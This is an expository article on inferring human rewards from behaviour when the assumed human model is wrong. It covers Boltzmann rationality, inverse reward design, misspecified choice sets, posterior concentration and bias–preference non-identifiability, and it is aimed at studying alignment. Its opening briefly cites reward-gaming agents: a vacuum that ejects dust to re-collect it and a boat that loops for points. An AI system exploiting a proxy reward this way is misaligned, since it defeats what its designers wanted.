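# Tempered, averaged and fallback updating when the model behind reward inference may be wrong

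## Rewards and choices as evidence of what someone wants

Reward inference is the study of how an agent, usually a robot or a computer program, can work out what a person wants from what the person does. What the person wants is represented by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each course of behaviour, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Good reward functions are hard to write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that ejected the dust it had collected so that it could collect more, and a boat in a racing game that looped in place for points instead of winning the race. In each case the designer had written a proxy reward in place of the true reward, the function that expresses what the designer wanted.

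An agent can treat a written reward as evidence about the true reward. It can also learn from a person demonstrating a task, choosing the better of two options, or pushing a robot arm aside. Each of these is more probable under some true rewards than under others, so the agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The agent starts from a list of reward hypotheses, written θ, each one a candidate for the true reward. The prior, P(θ), is the probability the agent gives a candidate before it observes anything. The likelihood, P(c | θ), is the probability that the person would make the choice c if θ were the true reward. Multiplying the two for every candidate, and dividing by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior:

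P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum runs over all candidates θ′. The posterior after one choice serves as the prior for the next.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayesian updating to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. They wanted a distribution over rewards because behaviour seldom singles out one. In their small example, the expert's favoured action leads by chance to one of three states, and a high reward on any of them would explain the choice. They also assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. This let them treat separate actions as independent evidence and multiply their probabilities, which is convenient but compounds any flaw in the likelihood with each further observation.

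The likelihood is where assumptions about people enter the calculation, and for that reason it also goes by the name of human model.

### The Boltzmann model

Most work on reward inference uses a human model that borrows its form from statistical physics:

P(c | θ, β) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c according to hypothesis θ, the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the model describes someone who chooses uniformly at random, whatever the rewards. At β = 1, an advantage of one unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

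The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward, since halving every reward and doubling β leaves each probability unchanged. Setting β = 1 is therefore not a neutral choice. Yet Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback.

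Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the exponential form by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by no more than a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann model is the most random distribution that fits this assumption, and a larger permitted shortfall gives a lower β.

With two options the formula reduces to a curve that depends only on the difference between their rewards:

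P(A over B | θ, β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is still the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

A small invented case shows the update at work. The owner of a garden robot sends it round the lawn when it could have gone straight across. There are two hypotheses, equally probable at the start. Under "spare the lawn" the route round is worth 1 and the route across 0; under "save time" the values swap. With β = 1 the owner would pick the route round with probability 0.73 if the lawn mattered and 0.27 if time did, so the agent's belief in "spare the lawn" rises from 50% to 73%. Had the agent started at 20%, the same choice would have brought it to about 40%. How far the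 belief moves depends heavily on β:

| Assumed β | Belief in "spare the lawn" after one choice of the route round | After three such choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

The owner does the same thing in every row. Only the assumption about the owner changes.

Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula once the modeller supplies the set of options the person chose from and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. When a person can switch a robot off, for example, the options are to press the button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone translates into the trajectory (the full course of behaviour) that the robot was about to complete, and pressing it translates into the trajectory so far followed by standing still. A press is then evidence that standing still was better. For a demonstration, the options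 are all the trajectories the person could have shown. A proxy reward is a choice from all the reward functions the designer could have written.

### A written reward as a choice

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward that produces good behaviour on grass and dirt, but does not think of lava, which the robot meets after deployment. To infer the true reward from the written one, or proxy, the researchers assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment, the setting she wrote it for.

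The rewards in the paper are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Write φ(ξ) for the feature totals along a trajectory ξ, w for the weights in the proxy, and θ for the weights in a hypothesis about the true reward. The likelihood is

P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β E[θ · φ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w, M)

M is the training environment: its states, the actions available in them and the effects of those actions, but no reward. The designer's model of the robot is π(ξ | w, M), the probability that a robot optimising the proxy w in M would follow the trajectory ξ. If θ is right, θ · φ(ξ) is the true reward of that trajectory, and E averages it over the trajectories the robot might follow. The proxy's weights therefore matter only through the behaviour they produce in M. The coefficient β measures how close to optimal the person is at designing rewards, and in one of the paper's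 approximations it also acts as a number of demonstrations.

The sign ∝ leaves out a normaliser, the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. The agent cannot drop this sum, because it differs between values of θ. If every possible proxy would look good under some θ, then this proxy looking good is no evidence for that θ. The sum accounts for most of the method's computation, because the agent must solve a planning problem for each possible proxy.

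*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple numerical example. The designer of a flight-shopping assistant would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only price, and the assistant buys a $6 flight with a layover. She then adds a penalty for layovers, and the assistant buys a $7 nonstop flight. She considers the job done, but she has forgotten about overnight flights.

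In a simplified version of this example, there are two daytime flights, a $6 one with a layover and a $7 nonstop, and two possible proxies, one leading to each purchase. With β = 1, a designer who cared only about price would write the proxy that buys the $7 flight with probability 0.27. The probability is 0.98 for a designer who minds layovers at $5, and also 0.98 for one who minds both layovers and overnight flights, because neither flight is overnight. If the agent starts with equal priors on these three hypotheses and sees that proxy, its posteriors are 12%, 44% and 44%. The agent learns that the designer probably minds layovers, but the odds between the last two hypotheses, which differ only on overnight flights, don't change. Under the literal reading, which takes the proxy as the true reward, the agent would conclude from the missing penalty that the designer doesn't mind overnight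 flights. Similarly, no trajectory in Alice's training environment touches lava, so her proxy carries no information about the weight on lava.

### Where the likelihood can be wrong

All of this depends on a likelihood that resembles how people choose. A model is misspecified when none of its settings matches how the data arose. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this normal, since the relation between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model now in use. An error can enter the methods above at five points.

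The model may assume the wrong level of rationality, β. People may find it much harder to demonstrate a task than to say which of two attempts was better, in which case a single β for both will be wrong for at least one. Ghosal and colleagues showed that the agent grows more confident as its assumed β rises, which is harmful when the person has made a mistake. If the owner of the garden robot pressed the wrong button, an agent that assumes β = 3 becomes 95% sure of the wrong hypothesis, while one that assumes β = 1 becomes 73% sure. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

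Systematic bias is a different problem, and no choice of β fixes it, because the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as noise around the true reward. Horter and colleagues illustrate such bias with the Linda problem of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read a description of an outspoken former philosophy student and judge whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be the more probable of the two. When there are two options, the Boltzmann model always gives the better one a probability of at least one half. It therefore cannot produce a steady majority for the worse answer at any β, and an agent that fits the model to such answers will conclude that the worse answer has the higher reward.

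Research in behavioural economics has found many such biases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions short-sightedness, optimism and the departures from expected value described by prospect theory. It also mentions a robot arm operator who acts on false beliefs about how the arm moves. In a grid with one reward near the bottom and a larger one at the top, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for the bottom because the top reward is out of view. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses this case to show that an agent that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a person who behaved exactly as the Boltzmann model prescribes would have to estimate the value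 of every action perfectly and err only when choosing between them.

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that misspecification also arises in parts of the problem other than bias, which gets most of the attention. The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over the options the person had, which the agent often has to guess. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. An agent that counts both packets as options infers that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same error can occur with written rewards, because the normaliser in inverse reward design covers every proxy in some large space, while the designer may have considered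 only five.

Inverse reward design also needs to know which environments the designer tested. It assumes that the proxy reward reflects behaviour in those environments, an assumption with some support in practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critical review of reward functions for self-driving cars, covered eight publications whose authors described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. But only one of the review's ten focus papers fully described the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so an agent is unlikely to have a complete record of the tests. If the agent's M includes lava that Alice never considered, the agent will treat her failure to penalise lava as evidence that she does not mind it. If M leaves out places she did test,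 the agent stays unsure about things she had settled.

Finally, error can enter through the list of hypotheses itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot cannot represent preferences about distance from the table. Since the posterior must add up to one, the push raises the probability of some hypothesis about something else. Keeping a full distribution does not help, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limit of their own method, which they do not expect to perform well unless the prior gives weight to something near the true reward. They add that their model of the designer's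 errors is simple and does not account for systematic mistakes.

Designers can test a human model against data before an agent relies on it. If the model fails the test or can't be tested, they have four remedies. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, usually below 1, before multiplying it by the prior, so that each piece of evidence changes the belief less. Averaging uses several human models, for instance with different values of β, and weights the conclusions from each by how probable that model is given the person's behaviour. A residual hypothesis, "none of the above", gains probability when every listed explanation fits the evidence badly. Under the literal reading, the agent skips inference and optimises the proxy reward as written.

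## What a wrong human model does to the inferred reward

Suppose an agent is learning whether a person prefers option A or option B. It considers two reward hypotheses: θ_A, under which A is worth 1 more than B, and θ_B, under which B is worth 1 more than A. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior of one half and assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 2, so it predicts that the person will pick the better option 88% of the time.

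The person prefers B, so θ_B is true, but a bias leads them to pick A in 12 of 20 choices. Inattention could cause this. If the person overlooks B 55% of the time and takes A without comparing, and otherwise chooses as the Boltzmann model describes, they will pick A in about 60% of choices.

The agent's belief is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(θ_A) / P(θ_B), which start at 0. Under the assumed model, a choice of A is e² times as probable if θ_A is true as if θ_B is true, so each choice of A adds 2 to the log-odds. Each choice of B subtracts 2. After twelve choices of A and eight of B, the log-odds are 2 × (12 − 8) = 8, and P(θ_A) is 0.9997.

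| Choices observed | Choices of A | Log-odds for θ_A | P(θ_A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 1 minus about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

Twelve out of 20 is weak evidence by everyday standards, since a fair coin lands heads at least that often in a quarter of runs of 20 flips. The agent ends up nearly certain because it only compares its two hypotheses with each other. θ_A predicts about 18 choices of A and θ_B about 2, so both fit badly, but θ_A fits better. A strong prior only delays the result. An agent that started 99.97% sure of θ_B would be at 50% after these 20 choices, and 99.97% sure of θ_A after another 20 like them.

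A lower β would slow the agent's move towards θ_A but not reverse it. At β = 0.4, the Boltzmann model describes someone who picks the better option 60% of the time, as often as this person picks A. The agent would then be 83% sure of θ_A after 20 choices and more than 99.999% sure after 200.

### The posterior settles on the closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a posterior as data accumulate when no hypothesis is right. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. The set depends on the model, where the prior puts its weight, and how the data really arise. When the model is correct, the set contains only the true value.

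Later work describes the set in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. If p(c) is the real frequency of choice c and q(c) the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) ln( p(c) / q(c) )

A hypothesis's divergence from the real distribution is zero when the two match and grows as the hypothesis assigns lower probability to things that happen often. For independent observations, Berk's set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that the posterior also concentrates near such hypotheses in models with infinitely many parameters, and gave the rate at which it concentrates.

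In the running example, the person's real behaviour has a divergence of 0.25 from θ_A's prediction and 0.65 from θ_B's. Each choice therefore moves the log-odds towards θ_A by 0.40 on average, for a total of 8 after 20 choices and 80 after 200. More data makes the agent more confident in the wrong reward. In a run of 20 choices, a person with this bias has about a one in eight chance of picking B more often than A, which would lead the agent to the truth by luck. In a run of 200, the chance is below 1 in 500.

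The general result, that the posterior concentrates on the closest distribution, holds only under certain conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which this need not happen, even though the prior gives weight to that distribution's neighbourhood. Berk also showed that when his set contains more than one hypothesis, as it can, the posterior may never settle.

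In a variant of the running example, the person picks A with probability one half, so the two hypotheses are equally far from the data. The log-odds then wander in steps of 2. After 100 choices, the agent will be at least 99.97% sure of one hypothesis in about three runs out of four, and which one is a matter of chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes the same point about a Bayesian choosing between two equally bad distributions. It adds that when there are many hypotheses, a bad one is more likely to lead for a while than it would be if the model were correct.

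That paper also shows that the posterior concentrates as fast as it would under a correct model if the set of hypotheses is convex, meaning that any mixture of two hypotheses in the set is also in the set. The agent's set of two hypotheses is not convex. If the agent allowed for a person who acts on θ_A 63% of the time and on θ_B 37% of the time, it could match the 60% exactly, but it would still conclude that the person mostly wants A.

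Divergence measures how close two hypotheses are in the behaviour they predict, but the person cares about how close they are in reward. The damage done by a wrong human model therefore depends on whether rewards that predict similar behaviour are themselves similar.

### When a small error in the model stays small

In the running example, the agent's model has to be quite wrong before the agent favours θ_A. A person who prefers B must pick A at least half the time, a divergence of at least 0.43 from what the agent expects of someone with that preference. With β = 0.2, the two hypotheses would predict A 55% and 45% of the time, and a divergence of 0.005 would be enough.

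Hong and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a small error in the human model always leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They studied maximum likelihood, which picks the one reward that makes the data most probable, rather than computing a full posterior. With a uniform prior, that reward is the posterior's peak, so their results are also relevant to Bayesian updating, though they do not cover the agent's confidence. The reward depends on a vector θ, and they measured its error as the squared distance between the inferred and true vectors. They assumed that under the correct human model, the true vector fits the data better than any other.

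Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the assumed model by less than ε in every state and under every reward. Every demonstrated action is the most probable one for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value.

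The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data, and only for the true reward. In those intervals, the person is much more likely to act than the model assumes. The intervals can be as narrow as the proof requires, so the divergence stays small even though every action in the data falls inside them. In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. When θ is almost 0, the person's bias makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more attractive. The agent sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is about 1, when it is about 0.

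Such a person is implausible. They would favour the demonstrated action far more than one right next to it, yet would seldom take it because the altered intervals are so narrow. The data could therefore be a poor guide to how they usually act. Hong and colleagues make the same point, and then look for conditions that rule out such cases.

Their condition is strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, for both the real person and the assumed model. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again as it rises further. Under this condition,

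E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[ D(π* ‖ π̃) ]

θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true reward, π* is the person's real behaviour, and π̃ is the assumed model of that behaviour. The left side averages over datasets, and the right side averages over the states the person visits. Halving the model's divergence from the real behaviour halves the bound on the reward error.

Ordinary behaviour can break the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The inattentive person in the running example also breaks the condition. Log-concavity requires the log-probability of choosing A to fall ever more steeply as A gets worse, but someone who overlooks B 55% of the time still chooses A at least that often, however bad A becomes.

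The paper also derives bounds on the divergence for two specific biases, a false belief about how actions affect the world and a tendency to undervalue later rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are large. With the values from the paper's gridworlds (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), the bound for false beliefs is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bounds of how much harm a realistic bias does.

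In three of these gridworlds, a person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. The ground was slippery, so 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated people underestimated the slipping or were short-sighted, while the agent assumed they were noisily optimal and tried to infer what the goal was worth. In the game Lunar Lander, the agent had to infer where the landing pad was from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In every setting, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

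A program was then trained to imitate flights collected from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the agent's model moved from near-optimal flying towards the imitated behaviour, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

These results are reassuring about the biases tested. But the unknown reward in each experiment was a single number, so two very different rewards were unlikely to predict nearly the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound where log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

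### Which departures leave the reward right

Skalse and Abate took the opposite approach and allowed every possible reward function. In their first paper, from 2022, the agent sees unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the person's behaviour perfectly under its assumed model. They asked whether this reward must agree with the true one, however the behaviour really arose. They used two standards of agreement: the same behaviour is best under both rewards, or both rewards rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

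| Assumed model | Same best behaviour if the person... | Same ranking of all behaviour if the person... |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | really is optimal and takes every optimal action sometimes | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | follows the Boltzmann model with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple description) | follows the same model with any weight on randomness |

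The maximum causal entropy model describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. For the Boltzmann model, the middle column covers any person whose most frequent action in each situation is the best one, whatever the exact frequencies. In the running example, a person who picked B 60% of the time for any reason would lead the agent to the right answer. The inattentive person would not, because they pick the worse option most often.

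The condition in the last column is much stricter. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model can be wrong about β and still rank all behaviour correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards. Any other departure from the model can make the ranking wrong. The guarantee for β assumes unlimited data and a free choice of scale, so it does not cover an agent that overestimates β and has seen only a few choices.

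Suppose the agent in the running example could infer any difference in reward between A and B. With β = 2, it would conclude that A is worth 0.2 more than B, which predicts a choice of A 60% of the time. This fits the observed choices perfectly, so checking the model's predictions against them would not reveal that B is actually worth more.

Both standards in the 2022 paper are all or nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced them with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. It is calculated by removing the parts of each reward that never change the ranking of behaviour, scaling what remains to length one, and halving the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank behaviour the same way, 1 means that they rank it in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means that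 they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst behaviour.

They criticised Hong and colleagues' use of the plain distance between reward vectors. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far away without changing the behaviour it leads to, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also objected that in most real cases many rewards fit the data equally well, and that the 2022 study leaves open when log-concavity holds.

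Using their distance measure, they proved that a human model withstands every small change in the person's behaviour if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. They then showed that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, has this property. For example, if A is worth 0.01 more than B, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 picks A 50.5% of the time, and if A is worth 0.01 less, 49.5% of the time. These rewards are opposites, but a bias of one percentage point in the person's choices can make one look like the other.

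Someone nearly indifferent between A and B loses almost nothing when the agent picks the wrong one, so this case is less alarming than it sounds. The distance does not reflect how small this loss is, because it scales both rewards up to length one. Skalse and Abate agree that very small rewards are not much of a worry by themselves, but show that fixing the size of the rewards in advance does not remove the problem. A large part of a reward can have no effect on choices, so the part that does affect them can be as small as before.

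Their results on the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, are harder to dismiss. Suppose a person can go from a start to an end directly or through a middle point, and treats a reward one step later as worth 0.95 of a reward now. Suppose also that the reward for the first leg of the detour rises by 0.95x and the reward for the second falls by x. For this person the two changes cancel, so their behaviour is the same for any x, and an agent cannot learn from it which of these rewards is the true one. But if the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.96, it values the detour 0.01x lower. With x = 1,000 the difference is 10 units, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

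In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would give a slightly wrong reward. In 2024 they proved that, however small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5 if actions have any effect on what happens next. People's discount rates are hard to measure, and published estimates vary widely.

The same holds for false beliefs about how the world works. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap round. The person thinks the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward might give 1 for any move that ends further right. Another might give −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground a step to the right averages 1 under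 both rewards, so the person behaves identically. On firm ground, where every step goes in the intended direction, the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

Hong and colleagues' bound shrinks as the error in the discount or the beliefs shrinks, whereas Skalse and Abate find no guarantee, however small the error. The results are compatible because the counterexamples need rewards that Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate note that an agent that knows only one transition carries reward can get the discount wrong and still find the best behaviour. An agent with a short list of plausible rewards is safer in the same way, but only if the true reward is on the list. The 2024 results are worst cases, so they do not show how often an agent with a sensible prior would encounter rewards like those in the counterexamples.

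Better data can help reward inference when people hold false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies people who compare fragments of behaviour and score each fragment by the reward along it plus the value they expect from its end point. In its example, two people share a goal, but only one believes the robot can walk through walls. The method recovers the same reward from both people's choices.

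### Wrong assumptions about the options

In the running example, an agent that knows about the inattention would treat a choice of A as weak evidence, since the person might not have noticed B, and would add only 0.45 to the log-odds. It would still subtract 2 for a choice of B, because the person must have seen both. From the same 12 choices of A and 8 of B, this agent would become 99.998% sure of θ_B, the true hypothesis.

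Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied mistakes of this kind by comparing the list of options the agent assumes with the list the person actually chose from. They set aside cases where the person does something the agent thought impossible, since the agent would notice and could switch to a safe default. They sorted the remaining cases into five classes, according to how the two lists overlap and whether the best option across both lists was available to the person.

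The experiments used four 20 × 20 grids with lava in some squares and a goal in one corner. The true reward combined a weight for lava, a weight of 2 for the goal and a penalty for each time step. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of lists per grid, for a total of 24 trials. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. The agent updated on this demonstration twice, once with the correct list and once with the wrong one, and planned a path from each belief. Regret was the true reward lost by updating with the wrong list instead of the correct one, so it could be negative.

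| Agent's list compared with the person's | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret | Typical effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short (A1) | Yes | 0.04 | Overconfident |
| Too long (A2) | Yes | −0.04 | Underconfident |
| Partly overlapping (A3) | Yes | −0.001 | Overconfident |
| Too long (B2) | No | 0.228 | Underconfident |
| Partly overlapping (B3) | No | 2.059 | No clear direction |

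The median regret was zero in every class, since the wrong list often left the agent's plan unchanged. The average was high only when the lists partly overlapped and the person had no access to the best option, and it was then about as large as the value of reaching the goal. A few trials with very high regret account for most of that average. The highest was 24.7, and with 24 trials and a standard deviation of 6.4, the average has a standard error of about 1.3.

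The severe failures happen when the person's choice is the best of the options they had but the worst of the options the agent thinks they had. In one example, the person could take only two paths, both long and crossing a lot of lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The agent assumed the person could also have taken shorter, safer paths, so it inferred that they liked lava and long paths, the reverse of the truth.

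The too-short and too-long classes in the first two rows mirror each other exactly, because swapping the two lists turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved more generally that the expected regret is zero if every pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped and the person would make the same choice from either list. A wrong list can still do harm in a particular case, because the losses and gains cancel only on average.

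The paper suggests that designers err towards assuming a long list, which makes the most harmful class of error less likely. This advice fails in the paper's opening example, where a shopper notices only the expensive packet of peanuts and so has a list of one. The agent's longer list also contains the better packet, which makes the shopper's choice the worst on it, and the agent again learns the reverse of the truth. A fifth grid, with a bias designed to be realistic, gave a similar result. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the agent assumed that they could have stopped anywhere. This wrong assumption led to a regret of 0.666.

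All of these are simulations with demonstrations in small grids, and most of the lists of options are random. Recent methods still assume what the list is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines several kinds of feedback in one Boltzmann model. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses among all the actions available in each state, and that a person supervising a robot chooses between switching it off and leaving it alone.

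### Telling a bias from a preference

An agent that tries to learn the bias along with the reward often cannot separate the two from choices alone. A person who mildly prefers A and a person who prefers B but often overlooks it might both pick A 60% of the time, and no number of further choices between A and B would tell them apart. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an agent cannot learn both a reward and a human model from a single dataset with only a preference for simple explanations to guide it.

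The agent needs information from elsewhere, such as tasks where it already knows what the person wants. The person in the running example could be offered a choice between a one-dollar and a two-dollar prize. If they took the smaller prize whenever it was in A's place on the menu, the agent could measure the inattention directly. Researchers have used this idea to estimate β and people's beliefs about how the world works. One driving study estimated a person's skill using the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which describes these studies, proposes dropping the human model and training a system to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known.

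This depends on people being biased in the same way in both kinds of task. A bias may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality treat their behaviour as fixed, which does not suit someone who is still learning the task. If the person in the running example gradually started to notice B, an estimate of their inattention made in the first week would be too high by the second, and the agent would give too little weight to their choices of A.

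## Testing whether the human model fits

An agent can test its human model with a posterior predictive check, which measures how surprising the observed choices would be if the model were right. The agent draws a reward hypothesis from its posterior, simulates as many choices as it has observed, and repeats this many times. If the simulated choices seldom look like the real ones, something in the model is wrong.

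In the running example, the agent was 99.97% sure of θ_A after the person chose A 12 times and B 8 times. Under θ_A with β = 2, the person should pick A about 17.6 times in 20, and the probability of 12 or fewer is 0.0014. Including the agent's remaining 0.03% belief in θ_B raises this to 0.0017, which is still so low that the model fails the test.

The check takes time to become useful, and the agent grows more confident in the meantime. After five choices, three of them A, the same probability is 0.11. Few people would count that as failing the check, but the agent is already 88% sure of θ_A. After ten choices, six of them A, the probability is 0.023 and the agent is 98% sure.

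Similar warning signs exist when the data are measurements. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) fitted a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave. As the data grew from 15 to 50 to 250 points, the model's uncertainty narrowed around the wrong line. They name two symptoms of a bad model, which are that the data fall outside its intervals too often and that the errors lean to one side.

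A failed check doesn't show which part of the human model is wrong. The 12 choices of A and 8 of B fit someone who wants A and chooses unreliably, with β = 0.4. They also fit someone who wants B and overlooks it 55% of the time. Lowering β to 0.4 is the easiest repair and lets the model pass the check, but the agent still becomes certain of θ_A, just more slowly.

### A bias that passes the check

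Suppose the person still prefers B but overlooks it 83% of the time, and picks A in 17 of 20 choices. The log-odds for θ_A are now 2 × (17 − 3) = 28, so the agent gives the truth a probability below one in a trillion. The check does not flag the model, because a count of 17 or fewer has a probability of 0.43 under θ_A. A person who overlooked B 86% of the time would pick A in 88% of choices, the same rate θ_A predicts, so the model would pass the check however many choices the agent saw.

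*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The Boltzmann model treats errors as noise, so it cannot be used to tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An agent that attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

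### Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from biases

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; conference version 2018) state this problem in its general form. They assume the agent knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every situation. The agent must then split that behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, including any biases.

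Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person does. Every reward is therefore compatible with everything the agent could observe. They also show, using a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the agent does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

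In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward is an average over planners, so it has no value until someone says how probable each planner is. The usual way out of such results is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward, and they exhibit three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

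| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Is never wrong |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Is always wrong |

These three explanations are short because a program can build each one from the behaviour in a few extra steps. Running any correct explanation's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than these three.

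A simplicity prior also does little to distinguish a reward from its negation. Reversing the reward in any explanation and adding an instruction to the planner to reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by only a few symbols. In the running example, someone who wants A and picks the better option 88% of the time is indistinguishable from someone who wants B and picks the worse option 88% of the time.

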